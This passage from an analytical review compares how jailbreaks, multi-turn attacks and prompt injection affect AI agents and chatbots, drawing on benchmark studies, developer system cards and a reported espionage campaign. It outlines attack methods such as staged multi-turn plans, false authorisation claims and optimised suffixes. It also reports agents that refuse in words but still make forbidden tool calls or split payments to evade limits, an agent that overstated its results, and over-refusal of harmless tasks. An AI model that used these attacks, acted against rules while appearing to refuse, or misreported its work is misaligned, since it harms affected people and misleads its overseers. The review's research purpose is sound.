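None of Franco's targets had tools. Some of the best evidence on how agents respond to repeated, adaptive requests comes from *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), which tested what happens when a user spreads a task over several messages. It used 44 AgentHarm tasks, each in four wordings.

The STING system uses several models to play a malicious user. One model invents a harmless-looking person and divides the task into stages. A second model speaks as that person to the agent. Two judges check each reply, one for refusals and the other for whether the agent has completed the current stage. The attacker uses their comments to try again or move on. STING tries up to ten plans for each task, with up to ten turns per plan.

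The table gives harm scores for English requests. The last column gives the scores for X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that other researchers developed for chatbots. Talokar and colleagues ran it against agents with the same tools.

| Model | Plain request | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans | X-Teaming, up to 5 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 28.0% | 32.3% | 2.2% |
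| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 57.2% | 61.8% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 67.8% | 72.7% | 27.0% |

STING roughly doubled the harm scores of three models. It raised GPT-5.1's by about ten points and Gemini 3 Flash's by five, which is within the margin of error. The plain requests already produced a good deal of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 16.0% is no better than the 13.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original AgentHarm tests. However, the newer model may be more skilled at the tasks it accepts, and the two sets of tasks are not identical.

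Part of STING's advantage comes from the number of tries. Each plain request got one run, while STING kept the best score from as many as ten plans. In the original AgentHarm tests, retrying alone raised scores by 13 to 23 points. To isolate the effect of conversation, Talokar and colleagues would have needed to give each plain request ten runs too.

X-Teaming, an attack designed for chatbots, scored lower against all five agents than simply asking. Talokar and colleagues attribute this to its design for chat. An attack that aims for a harmful answer can get one without the agent calling any of the tools that the harm score requires. The low scores show that a sophisticated chat attack may be a poor way to get an agent to act, but they don't prove that the agents refused.

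STING's results show the same gap between words and actions. STING counts a jailbreak when the agent completes every stage of a plan. On tasks whose wording named no tools, GPT-5.1 was jailbroken 49.8% of the time by this measure but had a harm score of 31.4%. Some models completed a stage by writing an answer from what they already knew instead of using a tool.

Talokar and colleagues also tested whether switching language helps an attacker. Earlier researchers had found that chatbots were easier to jailbreak in languages with little training text, as mismatched generalisation would predict. They ran STING in English and six other languages against three models, and compared the languages by hazard, the chance that a plan succeeds when all the earlier plans have failed:

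h(s | x) = Pr(S = s | S ≥ s, x)

Here S is the number of the first successful plan and x is the language. A hazard ratio above 1 means that attacks succeed sooner than in English. For GPT-5.1, no language differed clearly from English. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu (95% interval for Urdu 1.18 to 2.08). Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu (95% interval for Telugu 0.44 to 0.74).

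Rare languages thus gave attackers no consistent advantage against agents. Each model scored about equally well in every language on harmless versions of the tasks, which suggests that weaker tool use was not hiding a greater willingness to comply in rare languages. Faulty tool use may still explain the Qwen3-Next results, because in Hindi and Telugu the model often made the right calls but got output that did not serve the attacker's purpose.

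Reasoning before each answer helped, but more reasoning wasn't always safer. In English, the version of Qwen3-Next that reasons first had a harm score about 15% lower than the version that doesn't. GPT-5.1 was safer with medium or high reasoning effort than with none, but slightly safer with medium than with high.

### Long jobs and changing permissions

Whether an action is harmful can depend on what happened earlier in a job. For example, a manager may approve sending a confidential file to a consultant, but the approval may expire before the user asks the agent to send it. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) built 35 such workplace scenarios, where the agent's tool calls change files, permissions and accounts. They ran 22 families of attack against 13 models and collected more than 2,500 runs, averaging 14.7 turns each.

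Their main measure is the unsafe completion rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent does or enables something the scenario's policies forbid. They check mainly the executed actions and the state of the simulated workplace. Judging only the final response would have missed 22% of the unsafe completions.

The table shows eight of the models. The second column is for runs stopped after one turn, and the third is for runs in which the attacker still sends several messages but can't see the agent's replies. The last column gives the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed.

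| Model | Unsafe, one turn | Unsafe, attacker sees no replies | Unsafe, full attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 2% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 4% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 3% | 7% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 5% | 12% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 22% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 22% | 38% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 25% | 41% | 69% |
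| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 37% | 58% | 61% |

These rates include both jailbreaks and prompt injections. In 13 of the 22 families, at least part of the attack comes from the user, but others work through documents, tool results or stored memories, and many of those are prompt injections. Gradual steering, in which the user moves step by step towards a forbidden action, is the group closest to an ordinary jailbreak. Its rates are close to the overall ones, at 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20% for GPT-4o and 57% for Mistral Large 3. Attacks that combined tool calls were the most successful against every model and reached 66% for Mistral Large 3.

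Attacks succeeded between 1.6 and 4 times as often when the attacker could see the agent's replies. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest proportional increase, but the rise was three percentage points, compared with 21 for Mistral Large 3. Both versions of the attack sent several messages, so this comparison separates the effect of adapting to replies from that of persistence better than STING does.

Asif and colleagues found that every model's failure rate rose as the runs got longer. GPT-4o's went from 5% after one turn to 11% after four, 17% after eight and 22% over the full run, so a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed most of its failures. The researchers also stress that failures come late, but the evidence for this is weaker. In one set of 16 unsafe runs, none failed in the first four turns, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed at turn 19. Those 16 are a tiny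 sample of more than 500 unsafe runs, and the pattern doesn't hold for every model, since Mistral Large 3 failed 18% of the time within a single turn.

Repeating an attack also exposes more failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 3% of the combinations of scenario and attack led to an unsafe action on the first run, and 11% did so at least once in ten runs. The figures for GPT-4o were 23% and 51%. Single-run rates therefore understate the risk from an attacker who can keep retrying.

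It is less clear how often agents stick to a refusal. Asif and colleagues report that 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial refusals were followed by an unsafe action, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and 60% for Mistral Large 3. For the strongest models, these figures conflict with the main results. GPT-5.6 Sol is reported to have refused and then acted unsafely in 4% of attacked runs, but its total for all unsafe runs is only 2%. The large gap between strong and weak models is therefore more credible than the exact rates.

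BLINDSPOT also tested the models with the lasting effects of tool calls removed but the conversation and policies kept. Unsafe completions fell for every model, from 22% to 15% for GPT-4o and from 58% to 44% for Mistral Large 3. This test is the closest BLINDSPOT comes to comparing an agent with a chatbot. The results suggest that much of the weakness is already present in the conversation, and that acting in a changing environment adds to it.

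Models that refused more often were not reliably safer. Mistral Large 3 refused 33% of harmless tasks and still had the highest unsafe rate. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the safest models but completed only 72% of harmless tasks, whereas Llama-3.3-70B completed 97% and was only slightly less safe. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and Llama-3.3's good result in particular needs confirmation because the closely related Llama-3.1 70B produced malicious code for 60% of explicit requests in Saha and colleagues' coding experiments.

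### Developers' own tests

Anthropic tests whether its models refuse plain harmful requests when they work as agents. For Fable 5.1, it tested Mythos 5.1, the underlying model without the extra safeguards. The coding test has 61 requests for malicious tasks, such as creating malware, and 61 for permitted tasks, such as checking a website for weaknesses. Each request runs ten times. The computer-use test has 112 harmful tasks in a sandbox, including surveillance and large-scale abuse.

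| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests helped | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |

Even without a jailbreak, Mythos 5.1 did not refuse about one in ten malicious coding requests and 16 of the 112 computer tasks, though it may have failed to complete some of these. Opus 5 was the least likely of the four models to refuse malicious coding requests but the most likely to refuse harmful computer tasks, so how often a model refuses with one set of tools is a poor guide to how often it will refuse with another.

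These results also differ from Franco's. In Franco's chat tests, persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, but the models underneath the two products refused plain requests at practically the same rates when tested as agents. Fable 5 was also clearly more resistant than Opus 4.8 in chat, but Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and another model, Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety. A ranking for jailbreaks in chat therefore need not hold for direct requests to agents. The two kinds of test differ in both the setting and the attack, so we can't tell from this contrast which of these matters.

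Other parts of Anthropic's assessment agree better with Franco's results. In chat, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In an automated audit, it was more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check. An attacker could persuade an agent with this weakness by giving a believable reason, without using any unusual wording.

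OpenAI tests jailbreaks and agents separately. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two jailbreak tests, and Astra did better than its predecessors on both. The first, which OpenAI calls a static evaluation, used a fixed set of prompts. Attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so they are not static templates. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style. The second test used adaptive attackers over several turns, and a model passed only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed.

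OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If OpenAI also chose these prompts because they beat older models, the gap overstates the progress, since such prompts make those models look weak. To test agents, OpenAI used difficult examples from real use and judged the models' actions as well as their final answers. Astra avoided harmful actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company describes adding jailbreaks to these tests of harmful agent requests, so the tests can't show how much a jailbreak would increase the harm.

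Safety behaviour can also change between versions of a single model. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when OpenAI had switched off the separate biological classifiers. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. With the full production safeguards on, every version refused throughout. The model's training and the surrounding safeguards can therefore fail independently, and an outsider who tests only the finished product may not notice when one does.

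### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Criminals and spies need only an attack that works on their own task, even if other attacks succeed more often on a benchmark. Talokar and colleagues cite a real case that Anthropic described in November 2025 in *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them.

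According to Anthropic, the operators falsely told the agent that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. The agent then looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, exploited some, collected login details and extracted data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The agent also hindered the operators by overstating its findings and sometimes claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

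The attackers used persuasion, as people had done with chatbots for years, but here it led to real actions. Security firms carry out authorised attacks, so the same request can be proper from one customer and criminal from another, and the text alone gave the model no reliable way to distinguish them. The case shows that false framing can work on a deployed agent, but not how often. Anthropic describes attackers who got far enough for it to notice them. It doesn't say how many others the model turned away, or whether the model would have refused the same work without the cover story.

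### How far each kind of attack still works

Of the old attacks, static templates are the least likely to work. Franco's results are strong evidence that familiar encodings and stock role-plays have little effect on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in chat. They are probably also weak against agents built on these models, though that is untested here. An attack that fails in chat can still work on an agent. The AgentHarm template failed completely on Claude 3 Opus as a chatbot but worked on some agent tasks with the same model. None of the newer agent tests described above repeats that experiment.

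Persuasion remains a serious threat, but its success rate varies greatly between models, and it can work again on a new release after an earlier one resisted it. Agents may be especially vulnerable to false claims about who the user is, because many of their tasks are acceptable only with permission.

Adaptive attacks have worked most consistently. In chat, they sometimes succeeded against each of the three Claude models. In BLINDSPOT, they raised the unsafe rate of all 13 agents, though the best agents still resisted the great majority of them.

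Multi-turn attacks are a particular concern for agents, whose jobs often take many steps. Both STING and BLINDSPOT found more harm over a conversation than after one message, but STING also had more tries and BLINDSPOT included attacks that were not jailbreaks. X-Teaming's poor results suggest that not every multi-turn chat attack works on agents. The successful attacks kept the conversation focused on the agent's next step.

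Frontier models from the largest companies generally resisted these attacks better than open-weight models. In STING, the two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next, had the highest harm scores, and in BLINDSPOT the small Gemma 3 12B failed 19 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Llama-3.3-70B did better than several closed models, and Mistral Large 3, a large open-weight model, did worst of all, so training seems to matter at least as much as size.

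Refusal rates are a weaker guide to the risk of deliberate misuse when a model's parameters are public. The attackers in Franco's study were open-weight Qwen models with their refusals removed, and a person who runs such a model doesn't need a jailbreak. Refusals in an open-weight model still matter when a company runs it as an agent for customers, who can send it messages but can't change its parameters.

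## Why a model may refuse in words and still act

Refusal transfer is the extent to which the refusals a model learned in text also govern its tool calls. If refusal transferred fully, a model that declined to describe how to access a patient's private record would also decline to fetch it. If it doesn't, an attacker may not need a jailbreak, because the agent will carry out plain requests that the same model refuses in chat.

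### Measuring the failure

Gupta and colleagues measure failed transfer with a quantity they call conditioned divergence:

Δₘ = |{t ∈ T_R : unsafeₘ(t)}| ÷ |T_R|

Here t is one harmful request in its matched versions, and T_R is the set of requests that the model refused in chat. unsafeₘ(t) holds if the version with tools led to a prohibited call under mode m, which is either ordinary wording or jailbreak-style pressure. The formula leaves out requests that the model accepted in chat, so a model can't get a high score just by refusing rarely.

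Their benchmark, released in October 2026, has 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each subject has five tools, including one in education that changes a student's grade. The researchers recorded the tool calls five open-weight models produced, but none of the calls were executed.

| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, ordinary wording | Divergence, jailbreak-style pressure |
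|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-14B received 384 harmful requests and refused 289 of them (75.3%) in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, it made a prohibited call on 150 of those 289 (51.9%). So for about 39% of all the harmful requests (150 of 384), the model refused in chat but acted when it had tools.

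In the same figures, Qwen3-14B's refusals in chat only weakly predicted its behaviour with tools. Of its 209 prohibited calls, 59 came from the 95 requests it had not refused in chat, a rate of 62%. The rate for requests it had refused was only slightly lower. Llama-3.1-70B's refusals carried over more to tool use. It made prohibited calls on about 23% of the requests it had refused and 48% of the others.

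Most of the divergence was already there under ordinary wording, and jailbreak-style pressure raised it for only two of the five models. Qwen3-14B's rose by 14 percentage points. Mistral-7B's rose by six, which is less than the margin of error on either of its figures.

Command R 7B's low divergence is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes partly from how rarely the model uses tools. The model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

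### Refusing and acting in the same run

Conditioned divergence compares separate runs, but a model can also contradict itself within a single run. In one of Gupta and colleagues' transcripts, a user asks Gemma 3 27B to pull a patient's full record without an access request. The model replies that it can't, cites privacy law and asks for a patient number. In the same turn, it calls the record tool with an invented number to request the protected data.

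In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) counted how often six leading models of early 2026 refused a request in words but still acted on it. They gave the models mock tools in six regulated fields and tested seven scenarios in each, some with role-play or other jailbreak techniques and some without. They also used three kinds of system prompt. One was neutral, one told the model to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to call tools freely.

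Under the safety instruction, the models refused in text but attempted a forbidden call 219 times in about 4,500 runs, or 5%. All six models did this at least occasionally. The share of text refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 with the safety instruction. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, the share was 7.2% for Claude and 79.3% for GPT-5.2.

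Some of these contradictions are less serious than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira judged only the model's last message, written after its tool calls had returned. A model that looked up data, saw that it was sensitive and declined to pass it on would count as having refused and acted. The look-up is still a violation if the model had no right to the data, but the late refusal kept the data from the user. The mock tools also returned everything they held, so in most fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. DeepSeek V3.2 triggered the rules in 14.2% of legitimate tasks, though no other model did so in more than 4.5%.

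A model can also score well by avoiding tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21 to 33% for the other models. But Claude called no tool at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, only 11 to 24% were free of forbidden calls across all six models.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same contradiction without any jailbreak. They gave seven small open-weight models a tool that fetches web pages, then asked for help with 296 harmful tasks, each with a relevant page to use. The models fetched the page for between 7.8% and 89.9% of the harmful requests, and 33.6% of these calls came with a written refusal. When asked only to summarise the same page, the models fetched it at least 95% of the time, so the harmful purpose did make them less likely to fetch it.

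When a model fetched the page, it went on to give a harmful answer in an average of 74.5% of cases, although reading a page does no direct damage and a careful assistant might reasonably read one before deciding whether to help. Mistral-7B rarely used the tool but still gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge to 59.5% of all the requests.

### Which parts of an agent weaken refusal

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) turned a chatbot into an agent piece by piece to find out what makes agents more likely to comply with harmful requests. They gave GPT-4o ten such requests, three times each. It refused every time in chat, but as a browser agent on imitation websites it completed the harmful task in 33.3% of runs.

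| Set-up | Runs with an outright refusal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in chat | 100% |
| The user's goal also appears in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| The model also chooses its actions one step at a time | 73.3% |
| The model also sees web pages and its own earlier actions (the full agent) | 53.3% |

The researchers blame all three additions. A harmful goal placed among the operator's instructions may look more authoritative. Choosing one action at a time may hide the overall purpose, since a single step such as typing an address into a form looks harmless. The model refused 83.3% of the time when it had to plan all its actions in advance, ten percentage points more than when it chose them step by step. The agent software also rephrased the user's request before passing it on, and removing this step raised the full agent's refusal rate from 53.3% to 66.7%.

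These differences come from only ten requests, so a single one that changed from refusal to compliance in all three runs would move a rate by ten points. The component study is therefore a good source of hypotheses about the causes but too small to rank them. In the same study, outright refusals fell to 10% on real websites, but the agent completed only 3.3% of the harmful tasks because the pages were harder to use. Imitation sites may therefore make agents look more capable of harm than they are, without making them more willing to attempt it.

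Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested some of the same ideas on a larger scale. They gave eight open-weight models the AgentHarm requests in chat, then changed the setting in stages. First they added a system prompt that described the models as autonomous agents but gave them no tools. Next they showed the models tools, including the one that would do the harm, but told them to answer in ordinary prose. Finally they told the models to carry out the request with the tools. The table gives the refusal rate at each stage. In the third column, the system prompt had no instruction to call tools.

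| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
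| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference to how often it refused. Making the tools visible lowered refusal in every model, even though the prompt asked for an answer in prose, and accounted for 23 to 62% of the total drop. Telling the model to act accounted for the rest, so prompts that press for tool use explain a large part of the drop, but not all of it.

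The finding about visible tools seems to conflict with the browser experiments of Kumar and colleagues, in which models with dummy tools refused about as reliably as in chat. The results may differ because Rodríguez and colleagues offered each model the exact function it needed for the harmful task. The studies also tested different models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

The chat refusal rates may also exaggerate how well these models recognise harm. AgentHarm's tasks require actions that a chatbot can't perform, and in some replies the models only pointed this out. Rodríguez and colleagues did not count those replies as refusals, but the models still refused between 23% and 61% of the harmless versions of the tasks in chat. Some of the refusals that disappeared when the models were given tools may have been general caution about strange requests.

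These results also suggest that splitting a task into steps can explain only part of the gap. Rodríguez and colleagues measured refusal after a single exchange, before the purpose could get lost in a long task, and the gap was already large. When they let the models work through whole tasks, refusal rates changed by only six points on average, rising for four models and falling for four. Splitting can still matter when the goal is disguised, but the requests in this study stated their goals.

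An experiment with bank transfers shows that tools can also make a model less likely to follow ordinary rules. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models the same requests and rules, with and without a payment tool. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. In their example, a model refused in chat to send $2,000, but with the tool it sent $1,000 twice.

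Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never proposed breaking the rules. With tools, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63% of the simplest cases, and in 85% of cases where the request presented the transfer as an internal correction. Mistral 7B with tools broke no rules in the simplest cases but did so in 76% of the internal-correction cases. The paper's abstract says both models complied perfectly in text, but its results show that Mistral 7B suggested violations in up to 18% of text-only cases. Because the requests were ordinary business tasks, these results are evidence more about whether models still follow rules when given tools than about whether they refuse harmful requests.

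### What happens inside the model

As a language model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average these over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, and take the difference:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) ÷ ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The two μ terms are the averages, and dividing their difference by its length leaves only the direction. This r is often called the refusal direction because, in some models, adding it to the activations causes refusals and removing it prevents them. The refusal signal is a number measuring how far a new request's activations extend along r.

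Gupta and colleagues compared the signal for the same requests in chat and with tools, and found it weaker with tools in four of the five models, the exception being Llama-3.1-70B. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. When an unsafe run and a safe run were paired at random, the unsafe run had the weaker signal between 76% and 86% of the time.

To test whether the weak signal causes unsafe calls as well as predicting them, the researchers reset it in each run with tools to its value for the matching chat prompt, then let the model continue. This stopped 24% of the unsafe calls for Qwen3-14B, 20% for Mistral-7B, 34% for Command R 7B and 13% for Llama-3.1-70B. It stopped 90% for Gemma 3 27B, which had made few unsafe calls. When the reset stopped an unsafe call, the model usually made no call at all instead of a safer one. At least 80% of the calls that remained were still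 unsafe.

For Mistral-7B, strengthening the signal slightly cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests and left harmless tool use unchanged. But strengthening it enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed about nine in ten harmless ones. In the other models, strengthening the signal either removed most of the useful tool calls too or made the output incoherent. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls tools at all more than whether those calls are safe.

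Restoring the signal might recover so little because refusal also depends on things a single measurement misses, such as other layers or later words in the reply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several directions connected with refusal, and resetting one would leave the others weak. The direction was also a poor measure of refusal in some of these models. When Gupta and colleagues removed it in chat, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B refused more harmful requests rather than fewer. Llama-3.1-70B's results need particular caution because its rate of unsafe calls was 29% in the main test and 61% in the set used for restoring the signal.

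Rodríguez and colleagues propose instead that the model still detects the harm but has a higher threshold for refusing. A simple test fitted to activations from chat could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, though usually a little less accurately. They then compared requests with equal harm scores in the two settings. In chat, the models refused even requests with low scores, but with tools they mostly refused only those with much higher scores.

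The two accounts partly conflict. Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding tools moved activations along the harm direction no more than along random directions. If the same is true of Gupta and colleagues' models, part of the weaker signal could come from a general change in the input rather than a specific loss of refusal. That would also help explain why restoring the signal did so little. But the two groups used mostly different models and different layers, and neither experiment rules out the other's explanation.

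Rodríguez and colleagues also tested a jailbreak on requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools. They attacked each version with an optimised suffix, allowing 40 rounds of search. In all seven models tested, the attack broke more refusals with tools than in chat. For Llama-3.1-70B, it broke every refusal with tools and none in chat. For Qwen3-8B, it broke 92% with tools and 25% in chat, and for Gemma-4-12B, it broke 20% with tools and none in chat.

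This is stronger evidence than most that jailbreaks work better on agents, because it starts from requests that the model refused in both settings. But the percentages suggest only about a dozen requests per model. The algorithm also pushed the model towards a tool call in the agent setting and a compliant answer in the chat setting, and a tool call may be easier to trigger. The result may not extend to jailbreaks that rely on persuasion or to closed models.

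### Text training as an explanation

The most common explanation is that models learned to refuse mostly from written examples. Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models produce text and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the one for text. As evidence, they describe runs in which GPT-5.2 blanked out personal details in its written reply but included them in its tool calls.

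Their other results suggest that the separation is far from complete. In all six models, the instruction to check for authorisation raised the share of runs without a forbidden call by 15 to 42 percentage points. A written instruction could not do that if tool calls were largely independent of the model's understanding of safety.

Some models also seem to recognise the danger but find a reason to act anyway. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the role-play as a jailbreak in its reasoning and decided not to go along with it. It then tried to read four sets of passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would stop anything improper. Cartagena and Teixeira's software classified 87% of Claude's unsafe runs as acknowledging a risk and then acting anyway. The software matched keywords, and they did not measure its error rate, so the figure is rough. If the pattern is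 real, the model is misjudging who is responsible for safety, and a stronger tendency to refuse might not correct that.

Nawal and colleagues tested the training explanation. They fine-tuned their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. None of the examples involved tools. If refusal did not transfer to tool use, the models should have kept fetching pages for harmful requests.

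In three of the seven models, training on written refusals did carry over to tool use. It cut harmful fetches by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, while all three still fetched pages for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The other four gave no clear evidence of this effect. Llama-3.2-3B also fetched pages for fewer harmless requests, two models stopped fetching pages for harmless requests altogether, and Qwen2.5-7B produced broken output. The researchers ran one training recipe once per model and call the work a pilot. It shows that training on written refusals can affect tool use, but not how to get that effect reliably.

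An alternative is to train models on their actions. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained four open-weight models on whole agent runs, using a judge model that picked the safer of two attempts at the same task. They also gave the models a tool for refusing and an optional step for thinking about safety before each action. This halved Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on AgentHarm, from 18% to 9%. Phi-4, which was already cautious, mainly became more useful, but also somewhat less safe.

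The refusal tool had a large effect even without training. Agarwal and colleagues report that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful AgentHarm tasks as plain agents, but refused over 90% once they had the refusal tool and the safety step. An agent that can only call tools or report success may lack an obvious way to decline. With these additions, GPT-4o also refused 19% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%, though neither had refused any before. In the original AgentHarm tests, GPT-4o refused about half of the plain requests rather than none, so some of the increase in refusals of harmful tasks may come from how this set-up handled or counted refusals.

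Ordinary safety instructions also help, but unevenly. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, these instructions cut conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B. The rate fell only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B and hardly changed for Mistral-7B. When Nawal and colleagues combined a safety warning with a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls, harmful fetches fell from 57% to 43% on average across six models, but did not fall for Qwen2.5-7B.

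The evidence is consistent with text-heavy training being one cause, but nobody has shown that it is the main one. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gap arises in the original training on text, in safety training or in later training to use tools. Teaching a model to complete tasks with tools could weaken refusal even if its safety training included plenty of agent examples. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after each stage.

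### Do the results extend to frontier models?

Most of the detailed evidence comes from open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, because researchers can't examine activations in closed ones. Size alone does not predict the gap. In Rodríguez and colleagues' tests, the larger Llama model kept far more of its refusals than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model kept fewer. Their main experiments also switched off extended reasoning where possible. Leading agents often reason before they act, which might help them detect a harmful purpose they would otherwise miss.

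Cartagena and Teixeira found that frontier models had this problem too, at least in February 2026, but to very different degrees. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, a written refusal from GPT-5.2 was 11 times as likely to accompany a forbidden call as one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nawal and colleagues also tested three older closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which fetched pages for 21 to 44% of harmful requests and 93 to 99% of harmless ones.

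None of these studies tested models as recent as Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5.1 as an agent but did not include matching chat requests, so the results can't show whether refusals failed to transfer from chat to agent tasks.

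## Whether an agent's added parts remove old weaknesses or add new ones

An agent is more than a model with tools switched on. It may also have a memory, links to other agents and a good deal of ordinary software, and any of these can change how exposed it is to attack. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to exploit. The argument for this view has three premises:

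1. The same language model that answers in chat makes the agent's decisions.
2. Adding a component, such as a tool or a memory, does not repair that model.
3. Each component brings a new source of untrusted text, a new power to act, or ordinary software flaws.

The three premises are mostly true, but they don't quite support the conclusion that the agent keeps the model's old weaknesses and gains new ones.

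### What an agent inherits from its model

In the office assistant, one model chooses every tool call, but other designs leave less to the model. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers on agent security, distinguishes workflows that a developer fixes in advance from workflows that the model decides as it goes. If the firm fixed the office assistant's workflow, ordinary software would always find the contract, fetch the printer's web page and email the accounts department, and the model would only write the summary. Hidden text on the page could still corrupt the summary, but it could not redirect the email or add another step.

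The model's weaknesses may also be more or less serious inside an agent than in chat. In AgentHarm's chat comparison, the same jailbreak template worked much better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an agent than in chat, but less well on Claude 3 Haiku as an agent than in chat. A chat test can therefore reveal a weakness without showing how serious it will be once the model has tools.

Adding a search tool or a memory does not retrain the model, so it can't remove a learned tendency to give in to persuasion. But a new component can change what the model does. For example, the refusal tool and safety step that Agarwal and colleagues added led GPT-4o and GPT-5 to refuse far more harmful tasks. Other components can prevent harm even if the model behaves as badly as before. An email tool that delivers only to addresses inside the firm will not send medical records to an outsider, even if an employee persuades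 the model to try.

The argument's first two premises are about the model, but its conclusion is about the whole agent. To do harm, an attacker needs a way to reach the model, a model that complies, and a tool or output that turns compliance into damage. A design can block the attacker at any of these points without making the model more resistant.

### Where hostile text can enter

One way to test the claim that each component adds something new is to trace how hostile text could enter the office assistant. The table lists six possible entry points. The last three would matter only if the firm extended the assistant, which so far has three tools that the firm controls, no lasting memory and no contact with other agents.

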